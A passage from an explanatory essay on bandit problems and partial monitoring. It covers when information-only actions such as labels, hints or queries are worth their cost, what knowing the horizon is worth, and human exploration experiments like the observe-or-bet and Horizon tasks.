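|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | One action is best whatever happens |
| Easy | √T | Ordinary bandits, apple tasting |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | Label-efficient prediction |
| Hopeless | T | Guessing labels with no way to check them |

In Lattimore and Szepesvári's spam filter example, the difficulty of the game depends on c, the loss for answering "don't know". The filter can also label an email as spam or not spam, and a wrong label loses 1, but only "don't know" leads to feedback. The game is easy if c is at most 1/2. Below 1/2, "don't know" is the best answer when spam and other emails are about equally common, and at exactly 1/2 it can only tie for best. If c is above 1/2, one of the labels is always better than "don't know", and the game is hard.

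So a game's difficulty class depends on how much the decision-maker loses by gathering the information. The formal condition for an easy game is local observability. Roughly, when two actions are nearly tied for best, the decision-maker must be able to compare them using only actions that are also nearly best. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) contrasts this with global observability, where the comparison may need feedback from any of the actions. A game that is globally but not locally observable is hard.

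*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) uses a pricing problem to show how an ordinary business decision can depend on information-only actions. A seller offers a product at $1, $2 or $3 and sees only whether the customer buys. If the customer would have paid more, the seller loses the difference. If the customer doesn't buy, the seller loses $2.

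Suppose that of every 15 customers, 6 would pay at most $1, 2 would pay at most $2 and 7 would pay $3. Over 15 customers, prices of $1 and $3 each lose 16, while a price of $2 is clearly worse, losing 19. Offers at $1 reveal nothing because everyone buys, and offers at $3 reveal only how many customers would pay $3. To find out which of the two tied prices is really better, the seller must also know how the other customers divide between $1 and $2, and only offers at $2 show that. So $2 starts as a candidate for the best price, and the seller still needs it for information after the data have ruled it out.

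*Randomized Confidence Bounds for Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (Heuillet, Ahmad and Durand, 2024) lists dynamic pricing, learning from costly expert advice and some kinds of online monitoring among the hard games. It also describes partial monitoring as mostly theoretical, with few documented applications. The theory proves that information-only actions are sometimes indispensable, but it is weak evidence that practitioners often encounter them.

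### Why hard problems need T^(2/3) looks

Suppose the better of two guesses beats the other by ε per round, and each look means losing c. Because the outcomes are noisy, detecting the difference takes about 1/ε² looks, for a total loss of about c/ε². A decision-maker who doesn't look may lose about εT over T rounds. The regret is therefore at least about the smaller of c/ε² and εT.

The worst case is the value of ε at which they are equal:

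c/ε² = εT, so ε = (c/T)^(1/3).

At this value, the number of looks is 1/ε² = (T/c)^(2/3), and the regret is c^(1/3) × T^(2/3). With c = 1, the figures are as follows.

| Rounds | Hardest difference to detect | Looks | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 10% |
| 31,600 | 0.032 | 1,000 | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1% |

The horizon must therefore be about 32 times as long to justify 10,000 looks instead of 1,000 (10^(3/2) ≈ 31.6). Doubling the horizon justifies only 59% more looks.

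In an easy problem, the decision-maker can detect the difference between nearly tied actions just by playing them. Each test loses only about ε, so 1/ε² tests lose about 1/ε. Setting this equal to εT gives ε = 1/√T and a regret of √T. Over a million rounds, the regret is about 1,000, compared with 10,000 for a hard problem.

These are worst cases, and the T^(2/3) rate applies when the difference could be of any size. With a difference of 0.2, as in the example with two labels, about a hundred looks are nearly enough for 10,000 rounds, and the number needed grows only with ln T.

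Several methods reach this rate. One that Heuillet and colleagues build on compares pairs of actions and sets aside those that are clearly worse, but keeps playing any action needed for an unsettled comparison until it has played that action roughly t^(2/3) times by round t. Kirschner and colleagues prove that, with finitely many actions, IDS has nearly the best worst-case rate in every class. IDS usually minimises a ratio with squared regret, while the natural ratio for hard games has cubed regret. Minimising the squared ratio still keeps the cubed one within a factor of two of its minimum, so the same rule works for easy and hard games.

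### Drawing what each action reveals

A feedback graph describes such problems more simply. It has a dot for each action, and an arrow from one action to another if playing the first reveals what the second would have earned. An action that reveals its own reward has an arrow to itself. In an ordinary bandit problem, these are the only arrows.

Alon and colleagues proved that worst-case regret depends on which actions reveal each action's reward. Regret grows like √T if every action either reveals its own reward or has its reward revealed by all the other actions. If some action fails this condition but every action's reward is still revealed by at least one action, regret grows like T^(2/3). If there is an action whose reward no action reveals, regret grows like T.

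Hidden rewards alone don't make a problem hard. Alon and colleagues describe a police officer who stands in one of K places each day and receives a report of every crime. If the officer's own place is quiet, the officer can't tell whether it would have been quiet anyway, but could have found out by standing anywhere else. This problem is about as easy as one in which the officer sees everything.

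By contrast, suppose there are K ordinary actions that each reveal their own reward, plus one action that always loses 1 and reveals everything. The worst-case regret is about √(KT). If one ordinary action stops revealing its own reward, the rate rises to T^(2/3), because only the action that loses 1 can then reveal that reward. Their algorithm for such graphs reserves a fraction (δ ln K / T)^(1/3) of the rounds for exploration, where δ is the smallest number of actions that together reveal all the hard-to-observe ones. With ten actions and δ = 1, that is about 1,300 rounds out of 31,600, or 13,000 out of a million. *Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits* (2026) proposes a faster algorithm for the same class.

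The costly revealing action can be useful even when every reward is visible. Exploring only with it gives a worst-case regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds, whatever the number of ordinary actions, K. Trying the ordinary actions gives about √(KT), which is higher when K exceeds T^(1/3), or 100 for a million rounds. With 1,000 ordinary actions, the rates are 10,000 for the revealing action and 31,600 for the ordinary ones. With ten, the rate for the ordinary actions falls to 3,200, so the decision-maker should try those instead.

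### Rewards that an agent has to pay to see

Reinforcement learning has the same problem when a person must supply the rewards. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a clinical trial in which an expensive medical test measures each patient's outcome. In the paper's version of the bandit problem, the learner receives a reward every round but sees it only if it makes a query, which carries a fixed penalty called the query cost. Taking an action with a query always earns less in that round than taking the same action without one, so every informative choice is information-only. Krueger and colleagues conclude that neither optimism nor Thompson sampling can determine when the learner should query.

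They also show that the best plan is to gather information for a number of rounds and then stop for good. If gathering information isn't worthwhile now, it can't become worthwhile later, because the learner will have the same information in the next round and less time to use anything new it learns.

Their own rule estimates how many queries in a row it would take to change which action the learner estimates to be best. It multiplies this number by the query cost and compares the result with the expected regret of committing now. If it would take four queries at 50 each, the learner keeps querying only if the expected regret is more than 200, or some chosen multiple of 200. They tested the rule over 10,000 rounds with query costs of 2 and 50. It never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance varied less with the query cost.

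In a second set of experiments, the learner moved through small mazes for 4,096 episodes with query costs of 1 and 10. One rule set the number of queries for each action in each position to

episodes left × value of knowing the reward / query cost.

If knowing a reward is worth 0.05 per episode and a query costs 10, the learner makes 20 queries with 4,000 episodes left, but only two with 400 left. This rule did better in a corridor that forks at the end, because it didn't query rewards in the part that every route crosses. In a chain of ten positions with a reward only at the end, rules that simulated different numbers of queries did better. Never querying also did remarkably well there when the query cost was high. Krueger and colleagues caution that the tests were not a rigorous evaluation, but this result suggests that even a necessary source of information may not be worth its cost.

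In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) describe a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts near the small coin. It always receives a coin's reward, but to see that reward it must first go to a button and press it, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent can learn which coin is larger only by pressing it.

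An optimistic agent assigns the same high value to both coins, so it takes the small one, which is nearer. It doesn't see the reward, so its estimate doesn't change and it takes the small coin again. Adding visible penalties for distance from the large coin doesn't help, because collecting the small coin ends the penalties sooner. Posterior sampling can fail in the same way if pressing the button isn't part of the best policy in any environment the agent considers possible.

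Parisi and colleagues' alternative finds the action and position that the agent has tried together least often. If ln t, where t is the number of steps so far, divided by the number of tries exceeds a threshold, the agent goes to that position and tries that action. Otherwise, it follows its best current policy. After 1,000 steps, the ratio is 0.69 for a pair tried ten times and 0.07 for one tried a hundred times. They proved that the agent eventually learns the best policy, and the method did better than existing ones in a collection of small simulated environments. However, the agent presses the button because it tries everything, not because it estimates what an action would reveal or whether enough time remains to use that information.

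Later work has extended the setting. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers rewards that may stay hidden whatever the agent does, for instance because a human supervisor has left. The agent explores for a time and then assumes the worst about any reward it still can't see. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) studies measurements whose harm appears only later. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner also chooses which item to classify next.

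### Tasks that come with instructions

Meta-learning trains a program on many related tasks so it can learn a new one quickly. In 2021 Evan Liu and colleagues studied tasks where the environment contains instructions, such as a sign that shows which object to fetch. Posterior sampling never reads the sign because it chooses actions as if its guess about the task were right, and in that case the sign would add nothing.

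Information-only actions matter more when there are more possible tasks. If the program can see whether each attempt succeeds, trying three objects in turn wastes only one attempt on average. With 100 objects, the search is as long as in the hint example, but reading the sign takes no more effort than with three. These tasks are artificial, but manuals, signs and people who can answer questions are common outside simulations. Lu and colleagues give the example of a dialogue agent that may ask for details before explaining how to replace a light bulb. The question doesn't solve the problem, but it can prevent several useless answers.

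### When promising actions are informative enough

Many practical problems that involve costly inspection resemble apple tasting more than label-efficient prediction. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) mentions fraud detection, quality control and spam filtering. A bank learns whether a card transaction was fraudulent only if it pays to investigate, but investigating is also the best action when a transaction is suspicious enough.

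Grant and Leslie studied a version in which the chance of fraud depends on d features of the transaction. They proved that Thompson sampling's expected regret, averaged over its prior, grows no faster than √(dT ln T). A comparable bound for an upper-confidence method grows like d²√T ln T. In their simulations, practical approximations to Thompson sampling outperformed earlier methods. They found that standard IDS can make odd choices because the ratio may not reflect how much information a given transaction offers. A version with an adjustable weight on information avoided those choices.

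Heuillet and colleagues' own application is another example. A company wants to know which of a deployed classifier's predicted classes have too many errors. After each prediction, it can pay to check the answer or let it pass. Heuillet and colleagues set the losses so that checking is the better action whenever the error rate exceeds a chosen tolerance. In simulations with ten classes, their method needed 15% to 73% fewer checks than a fixed plan, depending on the tolerance and the pattern of errors, and was about as accurate. This saving supports choosing checks adaptively, but it doesn't show that information-only actions are valuable, because a check could itself be the best action.

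Promising actions can also provide side information. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Graphical Bandits Without the Graphs* (Liu, Zheng and Shroff, 2018) gives the example of a company that offers a promotion to one user of a social network and asks the user's friends whether they would want it too. Any user might be the most influential one. Liu and colleagues proved that ordinary Thompson sampling has nearly the best possible worst-case rate when each action reveals its own reward and, whenever one action reveals another's reward, the second also reveals the first's. This result doesn't require giving the algorithm information about who is connected to whom.

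The same is true of the advertisement, message and recommendation problems described earlier, where the decision-maker sees the reward and every option might be the best. These problems, together with the scarcity of documented applications of partial monitoring, suggest that ignoring information-only actions is often harmless in the settings where companies use Thompson sampling. But this partly depends on how engineers set up the problem. A recommendation system whose only actions are recommendations can't ask the customer a question, however useful the answer would be. Engineers could easily leave out the mixed assortments in the earlier shop example in the same way.

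### Telling the two kinds apart

The following features help to show which kind of problem a practitioner has.

| | Promising actions are probably enough | An information-only action may be worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the chosen action | Visible at once | Hidden unless someone pays for a check |
| Two actions nearly tied for best | Playing either one helps to compare them | Only a clearly worse action separates them |
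| Number of candidates | Few, or one trial is informative about many | Many, and each trial rules out only one |
| Source of information | Part of an action that might be best | A separate test, question, sign or expert |

We can check whether a problem requires information-only actions by removing every action that has no chance of being the best and seeing whether the remaining actions would eventually reveal the best one. In label-efficient prediction they would not, so Thompson sampling can lose reward in every round, and a decision-maker with a long horizon needs to request labels. In the hint example, the remaining actions are enough to find the best one, and the hint only makes this faster. Whether the hint is worth taking depends on how much reward it gives up, how long the search is expected to take without it, and how many rounds remain.

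The check needs repeating as data arrive. On the first day, the seller with three prices has no action to delete, since each price might be the best. Once sales have ruled out $2 as the best price, deleting it would leave the seller unable to learn which of the other two is better.

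## What knowing the horizon is worth

To decide whether labels or a hint are worth getting, someone needs to know roughly how many rounds are left, but often nobody does. The number of patients in a clinical trial is usually fixed in advance, as Besson and Kaufmann (2018) point out in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, but a website's operators can't know how many visitors it will get. UCB1 and Thompson sampling are both anytime algorithms, meaning that they run without being given the horizon.

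The loss from not knowing T is easiest to calculate for a simple rule that needs T, which is to test the options for a while and then commit to one.

### Test first, then commit

Suppose there are two actions, each with normally distributed reward noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the better action has an average reward Δ higher than the other. The decision-maker knows Δ but not which action is better. It tries each action n times, then plays the one with the higher observed average for the rest of the run.

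The trials of the worse action lose nΔ. The difference between the two averages has a mean of Δ and a standard deviation of √(2/n), so the chance that it points the wrong way is at most e^(−nΔ²/4). A wrong choice loses Δ in each later round. The regret is therefore at most

nΔ + TΔ × e^(−nΔ²/4).

One more trial of each action adds Δ to the first term and reduces the second by about TΔ × (Δ²/4) × e^(−nΔ²/4). These are equal when

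n = (4/Δ²) × ln(TΔ²/4).

With Δ = 0.2, this is 100 × ln(T/100). For 100 rounds it gives zero, so the decision-maker tries each action once, the minimum. For 1,000 rounds it gives 231 trials of each action, and for 10,000 it gives 461. Each tenfold increase in the horizon adds about 230 trials per action.

This rule is approximate because the exponential overstates the chance of a wrong choice. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) uses the normal distribution itself. The tighter rule it derives requires fewer trials for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds, but more for only 100. The table gives the exact expected regret under both rules for Δ = 0.2.

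| Rounds | Trials of each, simple rule | Regret | Trials of each, tighter rule | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 8.9 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 231 | 47.9 | 103 | 32.6 |
| 10,000 | 461 | 94.4 | 283 | 73.0 |

Picking an action at random and staying with it would lose 10, 100 and 1,000 on average. So with 100 rounds, even the right amount of testing gains little.

### The price of committing

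Garivier and colleagues' main result is that a separate testing phase at least doubles regret in the long run, however well the decision-maker chooses its length. They worked out the lowest possible regret for three kinds of method, as a multiple of ln T / Δ.

| | Any method | Test until the data are clear, then commit | Fixed number of trials, then commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap Δ known | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
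| Gap Δ unknown | 2 | 4 | No workable number |

The doubling follows from the rule that a method must gather about ln T of evidence against every rival model. When the gap is unknown, one rival has both averages close to their midpoint, with their order reversed. One trial of each action gives a total of Δ²/4 of evidence against this rival, so the testing phase needs (4/Δ²) × ln T trials of each, with a loss of 4 ln T / Δ. A method that never commits plays the better action most of the time anyway, and those plays rule out this rival without adding regret. Its regret comes only from ruling out the rival in which the worse action's average is higher than its true value by slightly more than Δ. Each play of that action gives Δ²/2 of evidence, which halves the loss to 2 ln T / Δ.

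Someone who has committed can't go back when the chosen action starts to do worse than expected. The result assumes that the testing phase alternates between the two actions. Without this assumption, as *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* also notes, an upper-confidence method that never stops "testing" would count as explore-then-commit.

A flexible stopping point can shorten exploration considerably. With a known gap of 0.2 and 10,000 rounds, Garivier and colleagues' rule alternates between the two actions until one's total reward exceeds the other's by 30. This takes about 150 trials of each action on average, compared with 283 for the fixed design.

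Their simulations with a gap of 0.2 agreed with the theory for long runs but not for short ones. A method that tests until the data are clear, without knowing the gap, did very well over short horizons. Other methods overtook it only when TΔ² was much larger than 10, which at this gap means well over 250 rounds. The penalty may also be smaller with more actions. When the best action has nine equally bad alternatives, one explore-then-commit method has at most a third more regret than the long-run minimum.

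The first column of the table also shows that knowing the horizon matters little in a very long run. Knowing the gap reduces the lowest possible regret by a factor of four, but knowing T doesn't reduce it, because some anytime upper-confidence methods already achieve 2 ln T / Δ. Any benefit from knowing T has to come from the smaller terms, which matter most when the run is short.

### Total, elapsed and remaining rounds

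The standard upper-confidence bonus for an action with n plays, √(2 ln t / n), depends on the elapsed rounds, t. Garivier and colleagues' UCB* uses the total T instead:

√(2 ln(T/n) / n).

For an action with 100 plays in a run of 1,000 rounds, the UCB* bonus is 0.21. The standard bonus for the same action is 0.33 after 200 rounds and 0.37 after 1,000. UCB* therefore explores less, and it had clearly lower regret than the standard version in the simulations. For two actions, it also has the best long-run regret and a worst-case guarantee proportional to √T.

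MOSS, which Audibert and Bubeck introduced in 2009, works similarly for any number of actions K. Its bonus depends on ln(T/(Kn)) and drops to zero once an action has been played T/K times, an equal share of the rounds. This removes the extra logarithm from the worst-case guarantee, leaving √(KT). Later researchers found an anytime version with the same rate, so knowing T improves this guarantee, too, by at most a constant factor. A third method, kl-UCB++, achieves both the best worst-case rate and the best long-run regret, but it needs T. In 2018 Besson and Kaufmann listed as an open problem whether any anytime algorithm could achieve both.

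An algorithm that uses T can have a good regret guarantee without having low regret. In Russo and Van Roy's test with ten actions, binary rewards and 1,000 rounds, MOSS, which uses T, had an average regret of 46.7, compared with 28.1 for Thompson sampling, which ignores T.

In UCB* and MOSS, T is also a constant. An action that nobody plays keeps the same bonus from the middle of the run to the last round, so these methods can still explore when there is no time left to use the result. A bonus based on the remaining rounds avoids this. The approximate Gittins index that Besson and Kaufmann tested gives an action with ten plays a bonus of 0.62 when 1,000 rounds remain and 0.43 when 100 remain. (The formula breaks down when the remaining rounds are about as few as the action's plays, so a program needs a separate rule for the end.)

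### Guess the horizon, then double it

The doubling trick turns any method that needs T into an anytime algorithm. The decision-maker guesses a horizon, runs the method for that many rounds, and, if rounds remain, restarts it from scratch with twice the horizon.

How much regret this adds depends on how the method's regret grows. If it grows like √T, each phase has about 1.41 times the regret of the one before, and Besson and Kaufmann's bound on the total is 3.41 times what the method would guarantee with a known horizon. The multiple falls to 3.33 if the horizon grows by a factor of 2.62 instead of 2.

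Doubling the phase length increases logarithmic regret more, because the early phases add nearly as much regret as the late ones. With phases of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 rounds and so on, ten phases cover about a million rounds. The logarithms of their lengths add up to 100, while the logarithm of the whole run is 13.8, so regret is about seven times as high. Besson and Kaufmann proved that doubling always turns regret that grows like ln T into regret that grows at least as fast as (ln T)².

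Squaring the guessed horizon each time solves this. If the first guess is 1,000 rounds, the next is a million, then a trillion. The logarithm of the guess doubles each time, so for methods with logarithmic regret, the total is at most about four times what it would be with T known. But a run that stops at 2,000 rounds spends its second half exploring as if it would last a million. For methods with √T regret, the proven bound after squaring is proportional to T, which guarantees nothing, though Besson and Kaufmann suspect that the actual regret is lower than their bound.

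They tried several schedules on problems with nine actions and 45,678 rounds, a number chosen so that no schedule would happen to end at the right time. Ordinary doubling from a first guess of 200 restarted too often and had high regret. A fast-growing schedule did about as well as knowing the horizon until it restarted at round 40,000, when its regret jumped. Keeping the data at each restart worked better in their experiments, but they had no proof for it, and keeping the data doesn't suit methods that permanently eliminate actions.

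Recent work on "improving bandits", where playing an action more often raises its reward, supports the view that not knowing the horizon worsens performance by a constant factor. The schedule in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) starts with a guessed horizon of four rounds per action. It spends half of each phase estimating how high the best action's reward will go and the other half exploiting, then doubles the guess. Its guarantee is weaker than the best possible one by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of actions.

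*Prior-Free Competitive Ratios for Improving Bandits* (Li, 2026) removed that factor. Without noise, Li's algorithm achieves the best possible rate at every horizon without needing T or the size or shape of the reward curves. A naive doubling schedule does not achieve that rate at every horizon.

However, a "constant factor" could still mean a serious loss, because the constants in this work are large. Even with T known, Li's simplest method is guaranteed to earn only about a seventieth of what the best of 100 actions would earn, while no method can guarantee more than about three tenths.

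### The knowledge gradient against IDS

Russo and Van Roy compared the knowledge gradient, which uses the horizon, with variance-based information-directed sampling (IDS), which ignores it. The first test had ten independent actions with normally distributed rewards, and the second was the linear problem with 30 actions and five features. The table gives average regret over 2,000 runs.

| Rounds | Knowledge gradient, independent | IDS, independent | Knowledge gradient, linear | IDS, linear |
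|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| 50 | 20.5 | 21.1 | 19.0 | 19.6 |
| 100 | 25.4 | 27.3 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| 500 | 45.3 | 48.2 | 43.0 | 34.7 |
| 1,000 | 62.9 | 58.3 | | |
| 2,000 | 80.0 | 68.4 | | |

The knowledge gradient was slightly better in short runs and clearly worse in long ones. In the linear problem, it fell behind between 50 and 75 rounds. With independent actions, it fell behind between 750 and 1,000 rounds, although the difference at 1,000 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

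This is weak evidence about the horizon itself, because the two methods differ in other ways. The knowledge gradient does worse in long runs because it sometimes settles on a poor action, and using T doesn't prevent that. KG*, which also uses T but calculates the value of several trials at once, had an average regret of 50.3 with independent actions over 1,000 rounds, compared with 58.4 for IDS. KG* had no such advantage with binary rewards or in the linear problem.

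Comparing the same method with and without T is cleaner. Zhou and colleagues' regularised greedy rule has both versions, and the two had nearly the same regret in the short runs described earlier.

Russo and Van Roy believed that IDS, Thompson sampling and upper-confidence methods could be modified to explore less as time runs out, but they left this for future work.

### Thompson sampling that counts the rounds

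Min, Maglaras and Moallemi (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties*, did this for Thompson sampling. The ordinary method draws from beliefs about each action's true average reward, which nobody could learn exactly without infinitely many observations. With m rounds left, the decision-maker can make at most m − 1 observations before the last choice. The simplest of their methods therefore

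1. draws a plausible average reward for each action from the posterior;
2. simulates m − 1 further rewards from each action;
3. works out what the estimate for each action would be after those rewards;
4. plays the action with the highest such estimate.

In the last round the method has nothing to simulate, so it plays the action with the highest current estimate, which is optimal. When m is very large, the simulated estimates nearly equal the drawn averages, and the method becomes ordinary Thompson sampling.

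In the earlier example, coin A landed heads in three of four flips and coin B in one of two. Thompson sampling flips B with probability 0.29 however many rounds are left. The new method never flips B in the last round. With two rounds left, it flips B only if B's simulated flip is heads and A's is tails, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3, or 0.17. With three rounds left the probability is 0.19, and it approaches 0.29 as the horizon grows. For coins, the new method takes hardly more computation than ordinary Thompson sampling.

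Min and colleagues derive this method from a more general model, in which a decision-maker can see future rewards but is penalized for using them. The penalty averages zero if the decision-maker doesn't use them. A weak penalty gives Thompson sampling and the ideal one gives the Bayes-optimal policy, with several methods in between that take more computation. Each penalty also gives an upper limit on the reward any policy could earn.

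These limits show that ordinary regret makes good methods look worse than they are. In one simulation with 500 rounds, their best method earned 88% as much as someone who knew the best action from the start would have. It earned 94% of a tighter limit, so about half of the apparent shortfall was unavoidable.

That simulation had five actions with very different noise levels. Reducing the uncertainty about an action's average to 0.1 took one observation for the least noisy action and 10,000 for the noisiest. The simplest method had much less regret than Thompson sampling. But IDS, which ignores the horizon, also beat Thompson sampling, so part of the gain probably came from not wasting rounds on actions too noisy to learn about.

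This method still doesn't choose the hint when it accounts for the number of rounds. However many rewards the program simulates, its estimate for the hint stays at −5, below its estimate for every box. The same applies to an upper-confidence bound that uses T or the number of remaining rounds. Knowing the horizon only changes how much these methods explore among the promising actions.

### What a wrong horizon costs

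This example again uses the two actions with a known gap of 0.2. The decision-maker uses the tighter rule but plans for the wrong number of rounds and doesn't revise the plan. The expected regret is as follows.

| Planned for | 100 rounds happen | 1,000 rounds happen | 10,000 rounds happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 7.5 | 71 | 709 |
| 1,000 rounds | 10 | 32.6 | 169 |
| 10,000 rounds | 10 | 57 | 73.0 |

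Planning for too short a run loses more here than planning for too long a run. Someone who expects 100 rounds tests each action seven times and then picks the worse one with probability 35%. If the run lasts 10,000 rounds, this plan loses ten times as much as the right one. Someone who expects 10,000 rounds but gets 100 never finishes testing and loses 10, only 2.5 more than with the right plan.

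Much of the large loss comes from ignoring the data after committing. Methods that keep learning can recover from a wrong guess, which is one reason anytime algorithms do so well. A wrong horizon matters more when every observation reduces the reward. In the hard problems with a T^(2/3) rate, a tenfold error in T changes the planned number of observations by a factor of 4.6, whereas in the table's problem it only adds or removes a couple of hundred trials.

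In the hint example, a decision-maker who doesn't know the horizon can still do reasonably well by opening six boxes and buying the hint in the seventh round if all six are empty. If the run ends within six rounds, this is what someone who knew T would have done. If it goes on longer, the expected regret is 11.4, compared with 6 for buying the hint in the first round. Jun and Zhang's plan of running UCB for 26,000 rounds before using the code works the same way.

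So in a long run, not knowing the horizon adds about 5.4 to the regret in this example, compared with 43.5 for never considering the hint, as with Thompson sampling.

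## What people and language models do

Psychologists have tested whether people give up reward for information and whether they consider how many rounds are left. The observe-or-bet task includes an action that only provides information, and the Horizon Task varies how many choices remain.

### Observe or bet

In each round of the observe-or-bet task, one of two lights comes on, and one light comes on more often than the other. The player can either bet on a light or observe. A correct bet earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, but the player doesn't learn the result until the end of the game. Observing shows the player which light came on but earns nothing.

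If the more common light comes on 70% of the time, betting on it earns 0.4 points per round on average. Observing always earns less, so it is an information-only action. As in label-efficient prediction, Thompson sampling and upper-confidence methods would never observe, and here they would earn nothing on average.

The player's best plan is to do all the observing before any betting, just as the queries should come first in Krueger and colleagues' bandit problem. Navarro and Newell (2014), in *Information versus reward in a changing world*, describe the standard rule, which is to observe until one light is likely enough to be the more common one and then bet on it for the rest of the game.

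How long the player should observe depends on the horizon. Suppose the player knows that the split is 70:30 but not which light is more common. When one light is k observations ahead of the other, the odds that it is the more common one are (7/3)ᵏ to 1. The best fixed lead at which to start betting is as follows.

| Rounds | Best lead | Observations on average | Points lost with this plan | Points lost without observing |
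|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 9 | 4.8 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 20 | 8.9 | 400 |

Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards introduced the task in 1966, with games of 1,000 rounds. Their participants observed about ten times as often as the best plan required, and they spread their observations over the whole game. They also divided their bets between the two lights, often in proportion to how frequently they had seen each one. With a 70:30 split, a player who does this wins 58% of bets (0.7² + 0.3²) instead of 70%. This can lose more points than observing too much. Observing in 200 of the 1,000 rounds loses 80 points, and dividing the other 800 bets this way loses another 192.

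Yiu, Sandbrink and Gopnik (2024), in *To observe or to bet?*, gave a 12-round version of the task to 60 adults and 75 children aged five to seven. A correct bet earned a coin and a wrong one lost nothing. When one door paid 75% of the time, the best plan was to observe once, in the first round. The 20 adults in this condition observed 1.7 times on average, but few of them can have followed the best plan, because six never observed and the other 14 averaged about 2.4 observations.

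Never observing was a small mistake in such a short game, because one observation raises the expected total only from 6 coins to 6.9. Children who observed in this version bet on the door with more evidence only 49% of the time, so they gained nothing from the information. When both doors paid equally often, observing was useless, but children still observed 2.8 times on average and adults 1.35 times.

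Yiu and colleagues report that adults in *Learning and choosing in an uncertain world* (Navarro, Newell and Schulze, 2016) learned to observe nearly optimally over several games. The model that best described them keeps a running tally of the evidence, in which older observations gradually count for less. The player bets once the tally passes a threshold. This threshold stays level at first and then falls as the last round approaches, so people who fit the model require less evidence when there is less time to use it.

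### When the lights can change

Observing again later in the game is a mistake only if the lights' probabilities never change. Navarro and Newell propose a model of a player who assumes a small chance of such a change in each round. The player learns nothing from betting, so their confidence drops with every bet. For example, a player who is 85% confident and assumes a 5% chance of change per round falls below 75% after seven bets. If 75% is the player's threshold for betting, they then observe again.

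In one illustration with 50 rounds, the model that allowed for change scored 21 points when the lights never changed and 15 when they did. A model that assumed no change scored 29 and −11 in the same two cases, so wrongly expecting change lost 8 points and wrongly ruling it out lost 26.

Navarro and Newell then had 108 people play five games of 50 rounds each. In half the conditions the lights kept the same 70:30 split throughout a game, and in the other half the favoured light could switch. People with stable lights observed more in the first ten rounds and less afterwards, as the model predicts. The instructions alone didn't produce this difference, since both groups behaved alike when they saw an identical sequence in the first game. They behaved differently on identical sequences in the third and fifth games, after experience with stable or changing lights.

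Both groups observed as if they expected more change than there was. The fitted model put the rate of change they assumed at 3.5% per round with stable lights, where the true rate was zero, and 7.5% with changing lights, where it was 1.6%. Navarro and Newell suggest that this is sensible caution, given how much a player can lose by missing a change. But they fitted ten numbers to 25 data points per person, so the estimates are only moderate evidence of what people assumed.

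### One choice left or six

In an ordinary bandit problem, people mostly choose the option that looks better, so they know less about the other one. If they pick the worse-looking option, they may want information or may be choosing erratically. Wilson, Geana and colleagues designed the Horizon Task to separate these explanations (*Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, 2014).

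Each game has two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. Their average payouts differ by 4 to 30 points, and each machine's payouts have a standard deviation of 8. The experimenters dictate the first four choices. The player then makes either one or six free choices, and the analysis focuses on the first free choice.

In some games, the dictated choices show one payout from one machine and three from the other. If people choose the less familiar machine more often when they have six choices left, they are seeking information, which researchers call directed exploration. In other games, people see two payouts from each machine, so neither choice offers more information. If people then pick the machine with the lower average more often when they have six choices left, they are choosing more randomly, which researchers call random exploration.

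The standard model gives the probability of choosing machine a as

1 / (1 + e^(−(R + αI + B)/η)).

R is a's average payout so far minus the other machine's. I is 1 if a is the less familiar machine, −1 if it is the more familiar one, and 0 if the information is equal. B is any preference for the left or right side, α is the information bonus, and η is the decision noise. If the less familiar machine is 4 points behind and the noise is 8, a bonus of 8 points raises its chance of being chosen from 38% to 62%. If the information is equal and one machine is 8 points behind, raising the noise from 4 to 8 increases the trailing machine's chance of being chosen from 12% to 27%.

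Games with one free choice serve as a baseline. As *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains, some people like or dislike unfamiliar options in general, and some choose more erratically than others. Comparing each person's longer games with these short ones removes those differences.

### How much of the randomness is random

Both effects are well established. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pooled earlier data from 1,392 people and about 169,000 games. With six choices left, people had a larger information bonus and more decision noise, whether or not the information was equal.

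"Noise" in this model includes anything the formula fails to predict, so people whose choices look random might be following a complicated rule. Luo and colleagues therefore trained several kinds of neural network to predict the first free choice, since a network can learn patterns that the formula leaves out.

| Correct predictions | One choice left | Six choices left |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 80.7% | 73.2% |
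| Neural networks | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Neural networks that know who is playing | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Neural networks, each person's first game only | 82.8% | 75.3% |

Giving the networks each player's identity reduced the gap between short and long games from 8 percentage points to 6, so some of the apparent noise came from personal habits. Most of the gap remained, and it was already there in the first game. This is good evidence that the standard model's simplicity isn't the main cause. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the rest may not be truly random, because the networks had no data on where people were looking or how bored they were. The percentages also combine games with equal and unequal information. An information bonus can bring two machines closer to a tie, which makes the choice harder to predict even if the noise stays the same.

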